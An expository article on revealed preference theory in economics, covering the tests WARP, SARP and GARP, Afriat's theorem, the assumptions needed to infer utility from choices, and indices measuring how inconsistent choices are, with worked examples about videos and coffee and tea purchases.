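# Revealed preference theory and its limits for inferring human utility from choices

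## What it means to infer a utility from choices

Economists use revealed preference theory to ask whether a single stable ranking of options could have produced a person's recorded choices, and how much of that ranking they can infer from the record. They usually express the ranking as a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. The American economist Paul Samuelson began the theory in 1938 with consumers who buy goods at market prices. Later economists extended it to firms, gambles, games and voting.

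### Options, menus and rankings

Suppose a woman opens a video service and finds a cooking lesson, a football match and a news report. Each video is an option, and the menu is the set of options available to her for that one choice. She plays the cooking lesson, which is her choice.

A preference relation is a ranking of the options that is complete (any two can be compared) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). A utility function u represents the ranking if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Utility maximization is the hypothesis that a person chooses an option with the highest u from every menu, and that u is the same for all menus. A ranking or utility function rationalizes her choices if it explains all of them in this way.

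Her first choice makes the cooking lesson revealed preferred to the football match and the news report, since she took it while all three were available. It doesn't show how she ranks the other two. If there are no ties, she could rank the three videos in six ways, two of which put the cooking lesson first. The next evening only the football match and the news report are available, and she chooses the match. The only ranking consistent with both choices is the cooking lesson first, the football match second and the news report third.

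The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this order, and so do 100, 2 and −7. If f is any strictly increasing function, f(u) is highest for the same option as u in every menu, so her choices fit both sets of numbers equally well. The statement "she likes cooking fifty times as much as football" therefore has no meaning in the basic theory, and neither does a comparison between her 3 and another viewer's 2. Economists have recognized at least since Vilfredo Pareto in 1906 that choices can reveal only which of two options has the higher utility, not the numerical values (Chambers and Echenique 2016, *Preface*).

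According to the same preface, the claim that people choose the best available option means very little until one restricts what "best" can mean. If the viewer may be indifferent among all three videos, then any choice she makes is a best one, and no record of her choices could contradict the hypothesis. A single choice cannot test it either, because contradictions can appear only across menus, as when she takes cooking from the menu of three and then football from a menu of football and cooking.

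The theory's original data came from shopping, where the analyst computes the menu from the prices and the shopper's spending, assuming that she spent her whole income. The analyst doesn't observe which alternatives she considered. In the chapter *Rational Demand* (2016) of the same book, a dataset is a list of pairs, each with the bundle of goods that a consumer bought and the prices at the time. Say coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, and a shopper buys three coffees and two teas for 8. She could have bought two coffees and three teas for 7, so the bundle she bought is revealed preferred to that one. In general, a bundle x bought at prices p is directly revealed preferred to a bundle y if p·x ≥ p·y, where p·x is the cost of x at those prices.

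### Utility as an index and utility as welfare

Economists use the word "utility" in two senses, and a person's utility in one sense can easily differ from their utility in the other. The first is an index that reproduces the person's choices by giving the highest number on each menu to the option they choose. The second is a measure of welfare, or how well the person's life goes for them.

Suppose a streaming service lists titles alphabetically and a viewer always plays the first one on the screen. A utility function that gives higher numbers to titles earlier in the alphabet rationalizes every choice he makes. It even predicts what he will play from menus he has never seen, as long as the service keeps listing titles alphabetically, but it does not measure his welfare.

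The utility index can be used to predict choices without any claim about what is good for the person choosing. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how economists fit a utility function to choices from the menus they have observed, then maximize it over other menus to predict choices they have not observed.

In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) revisit the classical questions of welfare economics using data on past choices instead of known utility functions. They ask whether a given allocation of goods could be Pareto optimal, or efficient, meaning that no reallocation would make one person better off without making another worse off. Their main theorem is that an allocation is efficient for some utilities consistent with the choices if and only if it is efficient under an incomplete ranking derived from the revealed preferences and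 convexity (roughly, the assumption that people do not dislike mixtures). However, many utilities may fit the same choices, and the allocation may be inefficient under the ones that people actually have. To call an efficient allocation good for people, welfare economics also needs the premise that people are better off with what they prefer, which choice data cannot supply.

### From pleasure to tests on data

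The welfare sense of utility came first. In *The Road to Rationalization*, the economist D. Wade Hands traces consumer theory to the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras, Carl Menger and others treated utility as measurable amounts of pleasure and pain. Critics attacked this hedonism. In the 1930s and 1940s, economists still held that consumers maximize utility but reduced it to a ranking of options, and they stopped using comparisons of utility between people as a basis for welfare economics.

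In a 1938 article, Samuelson complained that much of the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He wanted to derive the theory of demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. His restriction, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), is roughly that someone who takes A when B is available will take B only when A is unavailable.

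The weak axiom yielded all but one of the main implications of ordinal utility theory for demand. If a consumer maximizes a utility function, the effect of tea's price on her demand for coffee must equal the effect of coffee's price on her demand for tea, once she is compensated for the change in what her income can buy. The weak axiom did not imply this, though Samuelson claimed not to find the gap important. Hendrik Houthakker closed it in 1950 with a strong axiom (SARP), which also rules out longer cycles of revealed preference. As Beck recounts, the approach meant to replace utility now had the same implications for demand as ordinal utility theory, and Samuelson declared that he had been after this equivalence all along.

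Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that Samuelson advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938, and that the usual picture of him as a young behaviorist trying to purge economics of utility is misleading. Samuelson's 1938 article appeared in February, so its hostility to utility may reflect a position he held only briefly.

Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the analyst can observe a consumer's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at every combination of prices and income. No one has such data. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, credit Sydney Afriat with the decisive step. In 1967 he found the exact condition under which some utility function rationalizes a finite list of purchases. In 1982 Hal Varian gave a clearer account with a complete proof, named the condition the generalized axiom of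 revealed preference (GARP), and provided a fast algorithm to check it.

Marcel Richter's 1966 theory uses abstract menus with no prices, like the menus of videos. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) point out that Richter's analyst sees every option the person would be willing to choose from a menu, whereas Afriat's sees just one of them. In Richter's setting, an option she never takes from a menu must therefore be strictly worse than those she does take. In Afriat's, it might be equally good, so the analyst needs another way to rule out that she is indifferent between all options. The usual way is to assume that close to any bundle there is another she would like better. A bundle that cost strictly less than the one she bought then cannot be equally good, because she could have afforded a better bundle close to it. A log of video clicks has one click per menu and no prices, so neither approach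 can rule out indifference unless the analyst adds an assumption about ties.

### A theory as the set of observations it permits

The field had no systematic presentation before *Revealed Preference Theory* (Chambers and Echenique, 2016), according to the book's publisher. The book opens with abstract choice, followed by three chapters on consumer demand. It then covers production, random choice, choice under uncertainty, markets in general equilibrium, games and political science, and ends with two chapters on the mathematics these subjects share.

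The question of which observations a theory permits recurs throughout. In the video example, we can count them. Three videos form four menus with at least two options (the full menu and the three pairs). If an analyst records one choice from each, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible records. A strict ranking fixes all four choices, and the six possible rankings give six different records. Utility maximization without ties therefore permits only 6 of the 24 records. If the theory allows ties freely, it permits all 24.

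In *Revealed Preference and Model Theory* (2016), the last chapter of their book, Chambers and Echenique define the empirical content of a theory as the set of all its falsifiable predictions, and they show that some predictions are not falsifiable. For example, a ranking of bundles has a utility function only if some countable set of bundles (one that could be written out as a list, perhaps an endless one) separates every pair of unequally ranked bundles. Refuting the existence of such a set would require checking every possible countable set and finding that each fails, which could never be finished. Chambers and Echenique relate the problem to Karl Popper's point that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no finite search refutes "there exists a black swan".

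The hypothesis of utility maximization is that some utility function, which nobody observes, makes every choice a best one. Trying utility functions one by one is not a practical test, because there are infinitely many. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017) discuss a parallel case in which an economist sees the prices and output of firms and asks whether any of infinitely many possible technologies would make them consistent with equilibrium. An axiom such as GARP avoids this problem because it refers only to prices and purchases, and finite data can be checked against it in a finite number of steps.

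A theory of choice can be falsifiable in this sense without assuming that a person has a single ranking. In *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya consider theories in which a person has a fixed number of "selves", each with its own ranking, and a rule combines the rankings into a choice. They prove that such theories are fully falsifiable for a certain class of rules.

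Hands reviewed Chambers and Echenique's 2016 book in the journal *Oeconomia* in 2017. The publisher's description quotes him calling it "an extremely important contribution to the literature" and praising its effort to present the current theory as a tool for applied economists. His own history of the field is more critical. Hands argues that advocates of each new version of consumer theory promised firmer empirical foundations but never agreed on what its empirical content was. The book's definition largely resolves that complaint because it settles which datasets a theory excludes. But it applies only after someone has specified the options and menus in the dataset.

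### What an analyst must assume

An analyst who interprets a click on the cooking lesson as a preference for it must make several assumptions about how the record came about.

1. The analyst knows the menu. If the shop had only two teas left, the bundle with three was never available, and the shopper revealed nothing by leaving it.
2. The person compared everything on the menu. A viewer who stopped at the second title has not ranked the third below it.
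3. The person perceived the options as the analyst describes them. Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi in the belief that it is avocado cream. An analyst who credits Sam with a taste for spoonfuls of wasabi will predict badly. Consumer theory usually avoids the issue by assuming that all the consumer's beliefs about the options are correct.
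4. The ranking is stable across the observations. Someone who takes football in March and news in April may simply have changed her mind.
5. The ranking does not depend on the menu or on being observed. The arrival of a third video should not reverse her order of the first two, and neither should the arrival of a housemate.

Completeness and transitivity are mathematical axioms about a relation, and WARP, SARP and GARP are conditions that one can check on a dataset. The first three claims in the list, by contrast, concern the match between the dataset and the world, which the theorems assume. Stability and menu independence are harder to classify, because the formal hypothesis includes one ranking for all menus, but whether two evenings belong in the same dataset is a judgment about the data.

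That judgment can decide the outcome of a test. In another of Thoma's examples, a person drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her choices contradict each other if the options are "coffee" and "tea", but not if they are "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before a meeting". The finer description is surely more accurate here, but if options are described finely enough, each becomes unique to its occasion and no choice can conflict with any other.

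A failed test therefore does not show which assumption is false, and choices can pass the test even when one is. The viewer who plays the first title on an alphabetical list violates the second assumption every evening, yet his choices are consistent.

Some economists would reply that this asks too much. On the view Beck calls behaviorism, "she prefers X to Y" means only that she would choose X in some circumstances where Y is available, so there is no hidden ranking to get wrong. Thoma sees advantages in this view because it keeps economists out of disputes about psychology and lets their theory cover people who decide in very different ways. Beck answers that economists can keep these advantages and still treat preferences as mental states, if they define those states by what they do and leave open how the brain produces them. He also raises two older objections. The first is that Sam's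 choice reveals his preference only to someone who knows what he believed, and the second is that a preference that is just a pattern of choices cannot explain those choices. The behaviorist view has few drawbacks for predicting choices under unchanged conditions, but it is poorly suited to finding out what a person wants, because it treats preferences as nothing beyond the choices themselves.

Going from the index to welfare requires a further assumption, that what a person chooses is better for them. This assumption is neither an axiom nor a claim about the data, and it could be false even if everything in the list held.

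These distinctions suggest an order of work. Crawford and De Rock (2013) describe the core of it for empirical studies: the analyst first checks whether the data are consistent with utility maximization and, if they are, makes predictions and recovers features of the model. Inferring a person's utility has to start earlier, with establishing what was on each menu, because an error there can look like irrationality. Suppose a viewer chooses a cooking lesson over football one night, and the next night the lesson fails to load, so she watches football. If the log still lists the lesson as available, her two choices will seem to contradict each other. Once the menus are established, the analyst tests the choices for consistency, measures how serious any violations are, constructs a utility function, and then models the noise in choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Last, the analyst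 checks each assumption, as far as possible with evidence from outside the choice record.

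## Testing whether choices fit any utility

A record of choices fits some utility function if and only if the revealed preferences in it do not form a contradictory cycle. An analyst who knows the menus can look for cycles by comparing each chosen option with the options the person rejected. With shopping data, the analyst compares what the bundles would have cost.

### Choices from menus

Suppose a log has one choice from each menu, and the person is never indifferent between two options. Choosing x from a menu that also contains y then means u(x) > u(y) for any utility function u that fits the choices. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) forbids direct reversals, so someone who chose x from a menu containing y never chooses y from a menu containing x.

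WARP compares choices two at a time, but three choices can be inconsistent even when no two of them conflict. Suppose a person chooses A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}. Each pair of options appears on only one menu, so no choice reverses another, and the choices satisfy WARP. But a utility function would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), which together imply the impossible u(A) > u(A). SARP forbids cycles of any length, so these choices violate it.

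The three pairs allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible records. All eight satisfy WARP, but only six match a strict ranking of the options. The other two are cycles, one in each direction, and adding the menu {A, B, C} would expose them. Whatever the person in the example chose from that menu, he would violate WARP, because A conflicts with his choice of C from {A, C}, B with his choice of A from {A, B}, and C with his choice of B from {B, C}. WARP is therefore as strong as SARP if the record covers every menu of two or three options. Few logs cover nearly that many menus, so analysts usually need SARP.

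A computer can check SARP in three steps.

1. Draw an arrow from each chosen option to every option that the person rejected from the same menu.
2. Take the transitive closure. Wherever arrows lead from x to y and from y to z, add an arrow from x to z, and continue until there are no more to add.
3. Look for an option with an arrow to itself. If there is one, the choices contain a cycle and no utility function fits them.

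In the example, the arrows run from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. The second step adds an arrow from A to C, and then one from A back to A, so the choices fail the test.

If the log has finitely many options and no cycle, some utility function must fit it. At least one option has no arrow pointing to it, because otherwise we could follow arrows backwards until we returned to an option we had already visited, completing a cycle. We put one such option at the top of the ranking, delete it, and repeat with the rest. The resulting ranking places every chosen option above all the options the person rejected for it.

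Richter's congruence axiom provides the same test when indifference is possible and the analyst sees every option the person would accept from each menu. Suppose x is linked to y by a chain of options, each accepted from a menu containing the next. The axiom requires that if the person accepts y from a menu that also contains x, they accept x from that menu too. *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2014) presents Richter's theorem that the axiom holds if and only if there is a complete and transitive ranking whose best options on each menu are exactly the ones the person accepts. The theorem covers any collection of menus, even an infinite one. If the person accepts only one option from each menu, the congruence axiom reduces to SARP.

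Ordinary behavior can violate the axiom. Suppose someone prefers less sugar in her tea but cannot taste a difference of one gram. She accepts either cup when offered 10 or 11 grams, or 11 or 12, but when offered 10 or 12, she accepts only the 10-gram cup. Her first two choices reveal that 12 grams is at least as good as 11, and 11 at least as good as 10, so the axiom requires her to accept the 12-gram cup as well.

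Most logs show one choice per menu, and assuming that the person is never indifferent can be a strong assumption. Nishimura and colleagues instead extend Afriat's approach to menus by assuming that some options are better than others for everyone. Suppose a booking site lists two hotels, and anyone would rather pay 80 than 100 for the same room at the first. A traveler picks the second hotel when the first costs 80. If the first hotel later costs 100 and the second is unchanged, he should not switch to the first. He liked the second hotel at least as much as the first at 80, which is strictly better than the first at 100. Switching would therefore contradict his earlier choice, even if he is often indifferent.

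### Purchases at prices

An analyst only needs to compare the bundles a shopper bought with each other, not with the infinitely many others he could have afforded. Let xₜ be the bundle he bought on occasion t and pₜ the prices he faced. Then xₜ is weakly revealed preferred to a bundle y if y would have cost no more at those prices (pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·y), and strictly revealed preferred if y would have cost less (pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·y). GARP forbids any cycle of weak revealed preferences in which at least one is also strict.

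Two bundles at two sets of prices are enough to show how the test works. In this example, the goods are coffee and tea, sold by weight, and (2, 4) means two units of coffee and four of tea.

| Prices of coffee and tea | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10 |

Suppose a shopper buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). He spends 10 each time, though the other bundle would have cost 8. Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so he violates GARP.

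Another shopper buys (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 4) at prices (2, 1). She spends 8 each time, and the other bundle would have cost her 10, so neither bundle is revealed preferred to the other and she passes the test. Her purchases show that she likes each bundle at least as much as anything else she could have bought for 8 at the same prices, but they don't show how she ranks the two bundles against each other.

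A cycle with no strict preference doesn't violate GARP, because the shopper may be indifferent between the bundles. For example, when coffee and tea both cost 1, someone might buy 2 coffees and 3 teas one week, then 3 coffees and 2 teas the next. This shopper passes GARP but fails SARP, which treats any cycle among different bundles as a violation. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that SARP is the exact test for a utility function with a single best bundle in every budget, whereas GARP allows ties.

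### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximizes a utility function that increases with the quantities of goods must satisfy GARP. If xₜ is weakly revealed preferred to xₛ, then u(xₜ) ≥ u(xₛ), and if it is strictly revealed preferred, then u(xₜ) > u(xₛ). A cycle that GARP forbids would therefore give a bundle more utility than itself. Afriat's theorem establishes the converse, that some such utility function fits any finite list of purchases that satisfies GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues state the theorem as the equivalence of the following four statements.

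1. A locally non-satiated preference relation rationalizes the purchases. Locally non-satiated means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the person likes better.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all purchases s and t.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

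In the third statement's inequalities, uₜ is the utility of the bundle xₜ. Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret λₜ as the marginal utility of income, or roughly how much utility the shopper would get from one more unit of money on occasion t. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more xₛ would have cost than xₜ on that occasion. So the utility of xₛ can exceed that of xₜ by no more than its extra cost, converted into utility at the rate λₜ. If xₛ was cheaper, its utility must be lower by at least the saving, converted at the same rate.

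For the inconsistent shopper, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. Any violation of GARP leads to the same kind of contradiction. Around a forbidden cycle, every difference in cost is zero or negative and at least one is negative, so adding the inequalities would require zero to be less than or equal to a negative number.

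For the consistent shopper, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2λ₂. If both λs equal 1, the inequalities hold when both utilities are 0, when u₁ is 1 and u₂ is 0, and when u₁ is 0 and u₂ is 1. This confirms that she may prefer either bundle.

The difficult part of the proof is deriving these numbers from GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues sort the purchases into levels by how long a chain of strictly better purchases lies above each one. They then assign the numbers level by level from the top, making each λ large enough to satisfy the inequalities with the levels above. The numbers yield a utility function defined for every bundle.

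Demuynck and Hjertstrand add a simpler condition to the usual list. It requires only one number Vₜ per purchase, with Vₜ ≥ Vₛ whenever xₜ is weakly revealed preferred to xₛ and Vₜ > Vₛ whenever the preference is strict. These numbers only rank the purchases consistently, but surprisingly, if they exist, so does a well-behaved utility function that also covers all the bundles the shopper never bought.

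### Why the theorem needs non-satiation

Local non-satiation excludes the constant utility function, which assigns every bundle the same number and would therefore rationalize any purchases. It also means a shopper never prefers to leave money unspent, since there is always something slightly better to spend it on.

That reasoning depends on the shopper being able to buy slightly more of something, which is impossible when goods are sold only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of a café customer who buys one cup of coffee when coffee costs 3 and tea costs 2, and one cup of tea when tea costs 3 and coffee costs 2. He buys the more expensive drink each time, which violates GARP. But if he cares only about the number of cups, both choices were optimal, because with 3 to spend he can afford only one cup of either drink. Buying the cheaper drink would have saved him 1,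 which is not enough for another cup.

Matthew Polisson and John Quah showed in 2013 how to restore the test. If the customer could have spent the change on some divisible good that he values, he would not have wasted it, and his purchases of coffee and tea must satisfy GARP, even if the analyst does not observe the other good. The assumption that such a good is available is reasonable for most shoppers with bank accounts, but not for someone spending a voucher that expires the same day.

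### Why concavity adds no test

A concave utility function represents a person who never dislikes mixtures, meaning that an average of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either one. Assuming that a person has such tastes adds no testable restriction on their purchases, because by Afriat's theorem, if any locally non-satiated ranking fits the purchases, a concave utility function fits them too.

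To see why, compare two shoppers. One has the utility function x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is her quantity of coffee and x₂ her quantity of tea, so she does not care how the total is divided between the two drinks. The other has the utility function x₁² + x₂² and dislikes mixtures. He prefers six units of one drink to three of each. When the budget line is straight and the prices differ, both shoppers spend all their money on the cheaper drink, so their choices do not reveal his dislike of mixtures.

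*Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) points out that the result depends on linear budgets. Suppose a shop discounts mixed baskets, so that the same money buys six coffees, six teas, or four of each. A shopper buys six coffees one day and six teas the next. Both were best choices from the same set, so he must like them equally. If his utility function were concave, he would like three of each at least as much as either purchase. If he also prefers more to less, he would like four of each even more, and he could have bought that for the same money. His two purchases therefore rule out a concave, increasing utility function, though x₁² + x₂² explains them.

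Smoothness, in contrast, can be tested even with linear budgets. A shopper who buys (3, 3) at prices (1, 2) and again at prices (2, 1) satisfies both GARP and SARP. But any increasing utility function that fits both purchases has an indifference curve (a line joining equally good bundles) with a kink at (3, 3), because the curve must touch two budget lines with different slopes there. Purchases can therefore contradict an economist's assumption that utility is differentiable.

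### Running the test on prices

*The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) showed how to test whether purchases fit some utility function without assuming a particular formula for it. The procedure is like the one for menus, except that the arrows come from comparing costs.

1. Calculate what every purchased bundle would have cost at the prices on every occasion. Draw an arrow from xₜ to xₛ if xₛ would have cost no more than xₜ on occasion t.
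2. Take the transitive closure, as with menus.
3. For every arrow from xₜ to xₛ, including those from the second step, check whether xₜ would have cost less than xₛ on occasion s. If so, the purchases violate GARP.

The usual method for the second step takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of purchases. Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, gave an algorithm that needs only the square of that number. For a thousand purchases, that means roughly a million operations instead of roughly a billion. Their algorithm puts two purchases in the same group if one can follow arrows from each to the other. Every arrow inside a group is then part of a cycle, so the purchases satisfy GARP if and only if no arrow inside a group is strict. They also proved that no algorithm can test WARP, SARP or GARP on n purchases in fewer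 than about n log n operations.

Another method uses linear programming to look for numbers that satisfy Afriat's inequalities. It is also efficient, and if the purchases pass the test, it gives a utility level for each one.

If there are only two goods, comparing purchases two at a time is enough to test GARP, because any violation includes two purchases that contradict each other directly. Dziewulski and colleagues credit this result to Rose in 1958 and to Banerjee and Murphy in 2006. With three goods, purchases can violate GARP even though no two of them contradict each other directly.

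| Prices of coffee, tea and juice | Bought | Cost of 10 coffee | Cost of 10 tea | Cost of 10 juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | Coffee | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| (3, 2, 1) | Tea | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| (1, 3, 2) | Juice | 10 | 30 | 20 |

He bought coffee when tea was cheaper, tea when juice was cheaper, and juice when coffee was cheaper. No two of these purchases conflict. When he bought tea, for example, he could not have afforded the coffee. But together they form the same cycle as the choices among A, B and C.

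A shopper can satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) without maximizing a utility function. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) describe such a shopper by giving each pairwise choice its own "local" utility. They warn that the usual methods for recovering preferences and assessing welfare may not be informative enough for such people.

### What a failed test shows

A failed test does not show which of its assumptions is false, and most of the candidates do not involve muddled thinking by anyone.

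The record may combine the choices of several people. Suppose three housemates share a video account and vote on what to watch. From best to worst, the first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. When only A and B are available, A wins by two votes to one. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. The account's choices therefore form a cycle, even though each housemate has a stable ranking. This is a serious problem for applied work because, as Crawford and De Rock note, almost all expenditure surveys record what a household buys but not what each member consumes.

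Errors in the data can have the same effect. The shopper who bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2) looks inconsistent because the recorded prices changed between his purchases. Suppose the true prices were (1, 2) both times, but a clerk swapped them when recording the second purchase. Then he spent 8 the second time and could not have afforded (2, 4), so the contradiction disappears. He might also have formed a habit after the first purchase, received a bulk discount that the analyst missed, or failed to notice one of the options.

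When the data cover only some of what a person buys, the test also assumes weak separability. For groceries, this means that a shopper's ranking of grocery bundles does not depend on his restaurant meals, clothes and everything else he buys. Demuynck and Hjertstrand say that every empirical study of consumption relies on this assumption, explicitly or implicitly. Someone who buys ingredients for dinner in one week and mostly snacks in another may have eaten out more in the second week. His grocery purchases could violate GARP even though a single utility function explains everything he bought.

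To narrow down the cause, an analyst can relax one assumption and test again. Economists have developed tests that allow for habits, indivisible goods, nonlinear budgets and households whose members have different tastes. If a family's purchases fail GARP but fit a model with two decision-makers, disagreement within the family becomes a plausible explanation. However, the second model may fit only because two utility functions can fit more patterns of purchases than one.

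A test can be more informative if it adds an assumption about the utility function. Many economists assume that utility is homothetic, which implies that a person who becomes richer buys more of everything in the same proportions. If purchases pass GARP but fail the test for homothetic utility, Crawford and De Rock attribute the failure to the assumed form of the utility function rather than to irrationality.

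### What a passed test shows

Choices that pass the test fit some utility function, but the person may never have used one. For example, a viewer might always play the first title on the list. The strength of the evidence from a pass depends first on whether the choices could have failed the test.

Some sets of choices cannot fail the test. If a shopper's income rises while prices stay the same, and he spends all of it each time, he could not have afforded any of his later bundles earlier, so no two purchases can contradict each other, however he chooses. Gaps in the data can also make failure impossible. Crawford and De Rock cite a 1988 result by Varian that if all the prices or all the quantities of one good are missing, there are always values for them that make the purchases consistent. If a survey omits a good's price only on the days when the person did not buy it, the remaining data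 may still restrict what that price could have been.

Even when a contradiction is possible, it may be unlikely. The earlier shopper, who spent 8 at prices (1, 2) and 8 at prices (2, 1), has two budget lines that cross, with one third of each inside the other budget. She violates GARP only if both of her bundles fall within those thirds. Someone who picked a point at random on each line would do so with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and so would pass eight times out of nine. We therefore learn very little from her passing. More purchases at more varied prices would make the test harder to pass by chance.

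In 1987 Bronars proposed using this probability to judge how demanding a test is, and Crawford and De Rock describe his method as the most popular one. Its weakness is that few people choose random points on a budget line. James Andreoni and his coauthors suggested drawing the random purchases from those that people in the data actually made. This is more realistic, but it still compares utility maximization with only one alternative, and a test that would detect random shoppers might miss people who depart from utility maximization in other ways.

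The consistent shopper, for example, bought (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 4) at prices (2, 1), so each time she spent 4 on coffee and 4 on tea. Perhaps she always splits her money equally between the two drinks and has never considered whether she would enjoy some other combination more. Maximizing the utility function x₁ × x₂ also means spending half the budget on each drink, at any prices and any income. No further purchases made by her rule could therefore distinguish her from someone who maximizes x₁ × x₂.

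## Measuring how inconsistent the choices are

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and long records of choices usually fail it. One mistaken click among hundreds of sensible choices fails the test, just as choices with no pattern do. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, tested GARP on the food purchases of 494 households and found that 396 violated it at least once in two years. This is not enough to show that four in five households have no stable tastes in food. Passing can be just as uninformative, since on some budgets almost any choices would pass. Economists therefore measure how badly a record fails and compare the result with how badly random choices would have failed.

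### Three measures

The shopper who contradicted himself bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). He spent 10 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 8.

Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), from 1972, allows for a shopper wasting some of his money. For a number e between 0 and 1, we treat xₜ as revealed preferred to xₛ only if e(pₜ·xₜ) ≥ pₜ·xₛ, so xₛ must be cheaper by a margin. The CCEI is the highest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP (or the limit, if there is no highest). Our shopper spent 10 on each occasion, when the other bundle cost 8. With e at 0.9, we compare 9 with 8 both times, and the contradiction remains. With e at 0.8, we compare 8 with 8 both times, and GARP permits ties, so his CCEI is 0.8. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) interprets this as meaning that some utility function ranks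 each of his purchases above every bundle that was more than 20 percent cheaper.

The money pump index of Echenique and colleagues measures the profit a trader could make from the contradiction, as a share of the shopper's total spending. The trader buys (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 4) at prices (2, 1), paying 8 each time. He then sells each bundle to the shopper at the prices the shopper was willing to pay for it, receiving 10 each time. His profit is 4 and the shopper spends 20, so the index is 4/20 = 0.2. For a longer cycle of purchases x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the index adds up the savings pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) around the cycle, returning to x₁ at the end, and divides by total spending. The trader is fictional, and Echenique and colleagues take no position on whether real traders exploit people who choose inconsistently.

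In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed finding the largest set of purchases that satisfies GARP. Each of the shopper's two purchases satisfies GARP on its own, but the two together violate it, so we can keep half of the record.

In this example, the money pump index equals 1 minus the CCEI only because the shopper could have saved the same amount both times. Suppose we change only his second purchase.

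| Second purchase, at prices (2, 1) | Possible saving, first and second time | CCEI | Money pump index | Houtman-Maks share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) for 10 | 2 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/2 |
| (5, 0) for 10 | 5 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 1/2 |
| (10, 0) for 20 | 0 and 12 | 1 | 0.4 | 1/2 |

The CCEI depends only on the purchase in a cycle with the smallest proportional saving, because removing that link breaks the cycle. In the last row, the smallest saving is zero, so any reduction in the budget, however small, removes the link. The shopper therefore gets a perfect score, even though he paid 20 for a bundle when one he had revealed to be at least as good cost 8. Echenique and colleagues construct a three-purchase example in which the CCEI is 1 and the money pump index can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

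The measures also differ over long records. A single bad contradiction among a thousand purchases can lower the CCEI to 0.8, while hundreds of contradictions worth a few cents each leave it near 1. The Houtman-Maks share barely falls for the one bad contradiction but may fall a long way for the small ones, because it discards a purchase even when a tiny adjustment to the budget would have removed the contradiction. Varian suggested giving each purchase its own e, which shows where the waste occurred. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester's *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* also mentions a cruder approach, counting the violations.

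A log of video clicks has no prices, so an analyst can use the Houtman-Maks share but not the CCEI or the money pump index. Someone who chose A over B, B over C and C over A scores 2/3, because dropping any one of the three choices leaves two that are consistent.

A trader can profit from a shopper whose choices are consistent. In an example that Chen and colleagues use for another purpose, a shopper buys (0, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 1) at prices (2, 1). A trader who swapped these purchases would lose 1 on the first and gain 5 on the second. Yet the purchases satisfy GARP, because the shopper spent only 4 the first time, too little to buy (3, 1), which cost 5. Echenique and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring profit only around cycles that violate GARP. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions of the money pump, each characterizing a different notion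 of utility maximization.

### How hard they are to compute

The CCEI is easy to compute. An analyst runs the fast GARP test at e = 0.5, then tries a higher e if the choices pass or a lower one if they fail, halving the remaining interval each time. Ten tests locate the index to within 0.001.

The money pump index is much harder to compute, because each violation has its own value and averaging them requires finding them all. Echenique and colleagues had 26 four-week periods per household, which allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ cycles. They searched only the 95,225 cycles that contain two, three or four purchases. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that finding the mean or median index is computationally hard in general, and so impractical for large datasets.

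Computing the Houtman-Maks share requires searching over subsets of the purchases, and the number of subsets doubles with every purchase. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) could compute only upper bounds for a few participants, even though each person made only 25 choices.

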